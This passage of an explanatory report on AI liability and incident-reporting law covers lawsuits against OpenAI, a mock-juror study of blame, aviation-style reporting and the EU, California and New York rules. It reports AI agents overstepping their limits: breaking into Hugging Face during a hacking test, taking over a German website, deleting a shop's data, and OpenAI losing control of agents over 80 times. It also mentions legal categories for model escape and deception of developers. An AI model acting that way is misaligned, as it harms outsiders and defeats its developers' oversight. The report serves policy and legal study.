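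California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a complaint against OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing. He wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, take its profits from the conduct and fine it $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

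OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). None of the seven common deflections quite covers this reply, because OpenAI concedes the problem but says its competitors have it too. Anthropic's disclosure gives that claim some support. But if every lab has identified the danger, OpenAI could have foreseen it, which helps Bonta's case.

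The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the office was still assessing their replies as of 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to the same report.

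The EU's AI Act exempts research, however, and both companies' agents were being tested when they broke in. Constantin notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the law covers such tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that reading is wrong, the Act may protect outsiders least when developers deliberately reduce a model's safeguards.

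### Three rules on who answers for an AI's actions

LASST's suit relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the argument often attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

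AB 316 bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that its system did not cause it, or that someone else was at fault, as in a claim of "user error". LASST also still has to show that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access, because AB 316 does not remove that requirement. OpenAI may also object that AB 316 refers to harm to the claimant, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

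A narrower Colorado rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers only discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, so it would not help the owner of a deleted database. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), developers and deployers are each responsible in these cases according to their relative fault. If a court assigned 60 percent of the fault to the developer of a hiring tool and 40 percent to the employer, neither could shift part of its share to the software.

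The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products released from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product subject to strict liability. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a company owes, but the victim's own fault may. Only individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if they did not use it for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, and a business whose records an agent had deleted would need another basis for its claim.

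### Where jurors put the fault they first gave to an AI

A law can stop a company from blaming its AI in court, but jurors may still blame it privately. Nobody can see from a verdict what they did with that blame, because the AI is never on the form. Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases:

- A scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
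- A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI's warning to see a doctor, and fasts on a friend's advice.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- An agent asked to speed up a restaurant's website deletes the data of a shop on the same server.

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules that turn fault into payments, and could revise their answers while a calculator showed how much each party would owe.

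Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants gave it some fault in 37 percent of the answers about the deleted data and 10 percent of those about the fasting. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI, which gives little support to the idea that people blame AI because they treat software as a person.

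The 69 participants and a few others supplied 97 answers that gave the AI some fault. Blame leakage occurs when that fault moves to the victim or user once the AI is off the list. Nguyen and colleagues measured it in two ways:

- *Absolute leakage* assumes that the deployer should take the AI's whole share. It is the rise in the victim's share plus the rise in the user's share.
- *Proportional leakage* assumes that the three remaining parties should keep the same proportions to each other. If the AI's share was *a* percent, each party's expected new share is its old share × 100 ÷ (100 − *a*). The leakage is the amount by which the victim's and user's new shares, added together, exceed the expected ones.

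Three participants who read about the leaked novel began with the same answer, which gave the AI 15 percent. On the absolute measure, the expected new shares are 10 percent for the victim, 40 + 15 = 55 for the deployer and 35 for the user. On the proportional measure they are 10 ÷ 0.85 = 11.8, 40 ÷ 0.85 = 47.1 and 35 ÷ 0.85 = 41.2. The participants then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Absolute leakage (points) | Proportional leakage (points) |
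|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| Participant A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | | 0 | −7.9 |
| Participant B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | | 2 + 6 = 8 | 0.1 |
| Participant C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | | 15 + 10 = 25 | 13.2 + 3.8 = 17.1 |

A gave everything to the deployer. B scaled up all three shares, which counts as leakage only on the absolute measure. C raised the victim's share by 15 points, the same number the AI had held, and moved 10 points from the deployer to the user.

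Ignoring very small changes, Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 answers, or 73 percent. In 23 of these it went only to the victim, in 31 only to the user and in 17 to both. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. (The formula does not work for the other two, which had given the AI all the fault.)

The gap between 73 and 27 percent comes from different views of what the deployer owes. The absolute measure follows employment law, where an employer takes on the worker's entire share of liability. The proportional measure resembles how American courts often divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Someone who doesn't think an AI is like an employee has no reason to consider participant B's answer a leak.

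### What leakage costs a victim

Suppose the novelist proves losses of $100,000. Under comparative fault, where each defendant pays only its own share, the second answers would produce these payments:

| | Deployer and user can both pay | Only the deployer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Participant A | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Participant B | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Participant C | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The novelist gets $15,000 less under C's answer than under A's if both defendants can pay, and $25,000 less if the user has no money. In the second case, each percentage point of blame shifted from the deployer to the novelist or the user costs the novelist $1,000. Compared with proportional shares, C's answer gives the novelist about $13,200 or $17,100 less. Under Maryland's contributory negligence rule, the novelist could get nothing with any of the three answers.

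Nguyen and colleagues propose *joint and several liability* for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Under this rule, a victim can collect everything the defendants owe from either one. The novelist would receive $75,000 under C's answer even if the user were bankrupt, but would still lose the other $25,000 because the rule doesn't change the share of fault assigned to the victim. The rule can also be harsh, since a deployer with 1 percent of the fault might have to pay almost everything.

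Jurors who know about joint and several liability might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. There were few signs of this in the third phase. After participants learned about one of four rules with a fault threshold, 10 of 258 answers changed enough to cross it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. But the estimated effect of joint and several liability ranged from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise in answers that favoured the victim, so a modest effect remains possible.

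### How far mock jurors can stand in for real ones

All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which most American adults do not, and had completed at least 100 earlier studies on the same website, so they were not representative of the people who serve on juries. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. The rest read a paragraph about each case and a list of short statements about who could have prevented the harm. They heard no witnesses or lawyers, did not have to agree with each other, and knew that nobody would really pay.

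Some of the leakage may also have been reasonable. About 25 of the 97 answers came from the kidnapping and fasting cases, which were written so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. A participant who moved the AI's share to the user in one of those cases may have been following the facts. Others may have changed their minds on a second reading. No group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so the experiment cannot separate changes of mind from the effect of removing the AI.

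Real jurors would also skip the experiment's first phase, in which participants could blame the AI. They start with a verdict form that lists only people and organisations, so they may never think of the AI as having a share of the blame to reassign. A jury in a case like Lemkin's might therefore assign the deployer more or less blame than participants did after being told they couldn't blame the AI.

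## Incident reporting rules and what they do with blame

The mock jurors could read the facts of each case in a paragraph, but after a real incident, the company that built or ran the AI system holds most of the facts and may prefer not to write them down. Several laws now require companies to report at least some AI incidents to public authorities. Supporters of these laws often point to aviation, where pilots, airlines and investigators have shared accounts of failures for decades.

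### How aviation separates learning from punishment

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

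The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their errors. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection. NASA removes the names and publishes reports in a searchable database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. This immunity does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, and it does not protect an airline from lawsuits.

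According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, each country's investigation authority examines aviation accidents, as well as serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kg. Annex 13, which sets the international rules for these investigations, makes prevention their sole objective and excludes apportioning "blame or liability".

American law bars the NTSB's conclusions, including its finding of probable cause, from being used as evidence in suits for damages, but it does not bar the factual reports that investigators compile first. An injured passenger can therefore show a jury the aircraft's speed and maintenance history, and hire an expert to explain what went wrong.

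The NTSB also lets manufacturers help gather facts if they leave public statements to the board. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, after the company publicly blamed the driver's inattention. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

The NTSB could examine Uber's software because it was driving a car. No public body routinely sends investigators to study a chatbot conversation or a deleted database. Aviation investigators also know what evidence to expect, because aircraft have to carry flight recorders and only a few companies build large airliners. AI failures vary far more. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) mentions a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and face-swapping that defeated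 financial identity checks. An expert on one of these would not necessarily understand the others.

### What companies must report

The main AI laws differ most in how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly catastrophes, and injuries after theft or loss of control of a model | Serious safety incidents involving the most powerful models |
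| Usual deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some companies | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
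| Maximum fine | Set by each country; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

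### The European rules

High-risk AI systems include those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or identify people for the police. The European Union's duty to report incidents involving them can apply to hardly any systems until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. It did not change Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duty starts.

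Even after those dates, the rules don't apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If a risk model like the Dutch tax authority's were already in use and stayed the same, it could probably harm families for several more years without anyone having to report it.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, files the report and then investigates its own system. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. In aviation, by contrast, the state investigates. Under the Act, the authority that receives the report can also punish the company that filed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will receive reports from the providers that it alone supervises, and that it can also inspect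 those providers. American pilots objected to much the same arrangement before NASA took over.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an AI system has caused a harm, directly or indirectly, if the harm would probably not have happened without the system's failure. In one example, software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to make a wrong diagnosis. A company therefore could not avoid reporting just because a human was supposed to check the output.

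The draft is more lenient towards companies that blame users. It excludes incidents caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors", but includes those that follow from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider is the first to judge which applies, and if it decides that a user behaved unexpectedly, the authority may never receive the facts it would need to disagree.

The threshold for violations of people's rights is also high. The draft would require reports only of violations that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale"; its example is a system that frequently misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds. A single wrongful arrest like Robert Williams's might not meet that threshold. Deployers would have 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident, and would take over the provider's reporting duties if they could not reach it.

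The Act separately requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds the deadlines in the table. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to report but can dispute how quickly it must do so. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them a year later.

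act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine kinds of information that these reports must include, among them the chain of events, the harm, the company's response, the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. Companies must update the report every four weeks, send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documents for at least five years. Signatories must also let users and other outsiders report incidents to them, and must follow news reports and incident databases (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so a volunteer editor's database entry could start a company's reporting period.

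The duty to report cybersecurity breaches within five days looks broad enough to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, unless the Act's research exemption applies. OpenAI has used the European system to report its agents' takeover of a German website to the Commission.

### California's law and the hack it missed

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single event, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control
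- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not injure anyone or cause damage on that scale, and they were taking part in a hacking test. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, regards the narrower law as a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt, for instance when a model's unrequested actions increased the risk of a catastrophe.

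OpenAI had opposed SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes its change of position that August, and according to Fortune (2026), the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. Members of Congress had meanwhile demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. A wider reporting law would have entitled officials to at least some information without having to ask for it.

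The law also excludes from catastrophic risk any harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute (Mayer Brown, 2025). This is reasonable, but as in Europe, the company is the first to decide whether its own system contributed.

Even when an incident qualifies, California requires little detail. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A company that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs a portal where members of the public can also report incidents. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

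California exempts all these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and legislature an anonymised yearly summary. Because few companies build frontier models, the office may have to leave out much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company had the incident.

No penalty for failing to report an incident is publicly known under SB 53 or the AI Act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, but the complaint concerned the company's safety plan rather than incident reporting. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choosing and "communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing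 state law. It sued OpenAI that November, but the claims reported in the press were of kinds that existed before SB 53.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, but its 72-hour reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, so a developer may soon have to report the same incident to several states and the EU, each with its own form and threshold.

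### Why company lawyers discourage incident records

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies and governments to build similar collections and share them. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened, and McGregor blames the law of damages. A person who sues must prove harm, and an incident record describes harm. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so an engineer's honest account of a failure may become the best evidence against the company. When a jury found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's addiction to social media in March 2026, roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending.

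McGregor's explanation is plausible, but it comes from conversations and long experience, not a count of companies that stopped keeping records on a lawyer's advice. Embarrassment would also explain why companies report so few of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to their filings. Still, later events support McGregor's explanation. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, and within three months a non-profit and the state of California had both sued OpenAI. The suits may be justified, but lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that the company had said too much.

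According to McGregor, many companies keep records that avoid the word "incident", such as bug reports and user complaints. McGregor's article recommends that a company's lawyers turn its incident records into instructions for engineers without increasing its liability. This could make products safer, but it could also leave an injured person with a list of improvements and no account of the failure that led to them. Lawyers can often keep their advice confidential in court, but American law does not let a company hide a fact merely by telling it to a lawyer.

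Collecting reports of harm is also politically difficult for governments. McGregor notes that governments have long collected reports of security flaws, because companies also benefit from learning about them. Reports of harm mainly expose companies to claims, so companies have more reason to oppose collecting them.

### Should the reports be secret?

Protection works best for near misses. If an agent almost deletes a hospital's records and someone stops it, no patient needs compensation, but other hospitals would benefit from an honest account. The United crew's mistake in 1974 was also a near miss.

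Secrecy after harm can deprive victims of evidence they need. Victims of Robodebt could reopen their settlement because a royal commission had uncovered evidence about what officials knew, and the students at Kenwood relied on an inspector general's published findings. Publicity can also improve the technology. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. But while an audit measures every product in the same way, incident reports come only from companies that notice and admit their failures, so publishing them could make the most honest company look the most dangerous.

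The aviation example only weakly supports protecting companies from lawsuits in return for candour. The immunity introduced in 1976 helps pilots keep their licences, but passengers can still sue the airline. If an AI developer could not be sued over anything it reported, victims could not recover their losses from it in court.

The AI rules offer companies secrecy without much legal protection. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form, states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the harm. A report therefore does not automatically count as an admission, but this does not stop a court from considering the facts in it. California's exemption keeps journalists from requesting a report but does not by itself prevent a judge from ordering the company to produce its copy. A cautious company will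 therefore write as little as the form allows, and a victim may not know that there is a report to ask for.

European victims may have a better chance of obtaining documents. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on the companies it supervises, including the companies' names and any fines. But if it reads a report and takes no action, the public may never hear of the incident.

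Several proposals try to get both candour and evidence. McGregor wants governments to begin with security incidents and add other harms later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the competing terms and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting this way should meet less opposition, but it would initially miss much of what victims complain about, such as wrongful arrests and suicides. Allmendinger and colleagues cite some researchers who want developers to report safety-critical information to the government, and others who want listed companies to disclose incidents on Form 8-K, the public notice that American investors receive within days of an important event. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have used that form while they were not filing with the SEC.

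These ideas could be combined, with a detailed private report for regulators and a short public one. The NTSB's practice suggests that the public report could state what happened, when and under whose control, while the private one would contain the company's analysis of why. An injured person would then have facts to start from, and engineers could speculate about causes without giving the other side material to use in court. The weakness is that the company would usually decide whether an event was a near miss or a harm.

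### Three past incidents under the new rules

The table below is an original analysis of whether Cruise's crash, Air Canada's wrong answer and Adam Raine's death would have been reportable under rules like these. It is not a ruling or a regulator's view. It ignores the rules' starting dates because all three events happened before most of the rules applied.

| | Cruise | Air Canada | Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
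| US crash reporting order | Yes, by Cruise | No | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | No, because motor vehicles have separate rules | No, because a fare chatbot is not high-risk | Probably not, because a general chatbot is not high-risk |
| EU, general-purpose models | No | No sign that the chatbot used such a model | Possibly, by OpenAI, within 10 days of reasonably suspecting a link |
| California and New York | No | No | Probably not |

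A report is also more useful if it contains facts that could contradict the company's excuse. Five such facts would have mattered in these cases. The next table compares them with the draft European form, the code for general-purpose models and California's four items.

| Fact | EU form for high-risk systems | EU code for general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the system at the time | Yes, in outline | Only as part of the chain of events | No |
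| What warnings people had received | No | No | No |
| Earlier similar events | No | Yes, including near misses | No |
| Who supplied the parts | No | Only the model involved | No |
| What the company changed afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |

Companies could still mention any of this in a general description, but a specific question makes it easier to notice when they leave something out and to prove that an answer is false.

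The crash reporting order already covered this crash, but Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. Asking who controlled the car from the first impact until its final stop would have separated the human driver's collision from what Cruise's software did next. Cruise could still have concealed the dragging, but it would have had to make a false statement rather than just leave it out.

A requirement to attach the complete video would have helped more, because the recording showed the dragging. The European ban on interfering with evidence is a useful model. The Commission's draft guidance applies it to changes in log files and sensor data that would make an incident harder to reconstruct.

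No authority would have received a report about the C$650 that Jake Moffatt lost after Air Canada's chatbot misled him. Even if the chatbot had been high-risk, the Commission's draft treats property damage as serious only when the property can no longer serve its purpose. Fully investigating every wrong fare would be absurd, but the same answer could have misled many passengers. If 1,000 people had each lost C$650, the airline would have kept C$650,000 that it owed them, even though no single loss came close to the threshold.

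Paeth and colleagues recommend linking such repeated failures, and the European code lets companies group them in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. For a fare chatbot, a yearly count of complaints sent to a consumer regulator might be enough.

The tribunal did not have the number of earlier complaints, which would have helped it judge Air Canada's argument about the link to the correct rule. If dozens of passengers had believed the chatbot despite the link, the airline could hardly have called Moffatt careless. Air Canada also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or who had built it.

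The one death in the Raine case is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The law also covers a single death after loss of control of a model, but ChatGPT was answering its user in the ordinary way, which is hard to call loss of control. GPT-4o may also have been too small to count as a frontier model. The European reporting duty for general-purpose models fits better because it covers any death that the company reasonably suspects its model led to, directly or indirectly. It is less clear whether that includes a death in California.

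A company could also use OpenAI's arguments about causation and misuse to conclude that it has nothing to report. The draft guidance on high-risk systems would not bind OpenAI here, but under it a provider could leave out a death by calling the use unexpected. OpenAI would struggle to honestly call use for self-harm unexpected, because its own terms prohibited it.

If OpenAI did report, the most useful part would be a record of when it first noticed its safeguards weakening in long conversations and how often this happened. That would help a regulator judge whether Adam's use was unexpected. The code also requires an account of any safeguards that failed, though it refers to safeguards against "systemic" risks, and OpenAI might say its suicide protections are not among them.

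The number of times ChatGPT told Adam to seek help would go under warnings, along with the number of any messages OpenAI's monitoring had flagged. A regulator would then have, within weeks, facts that became public only through the lawsuit.
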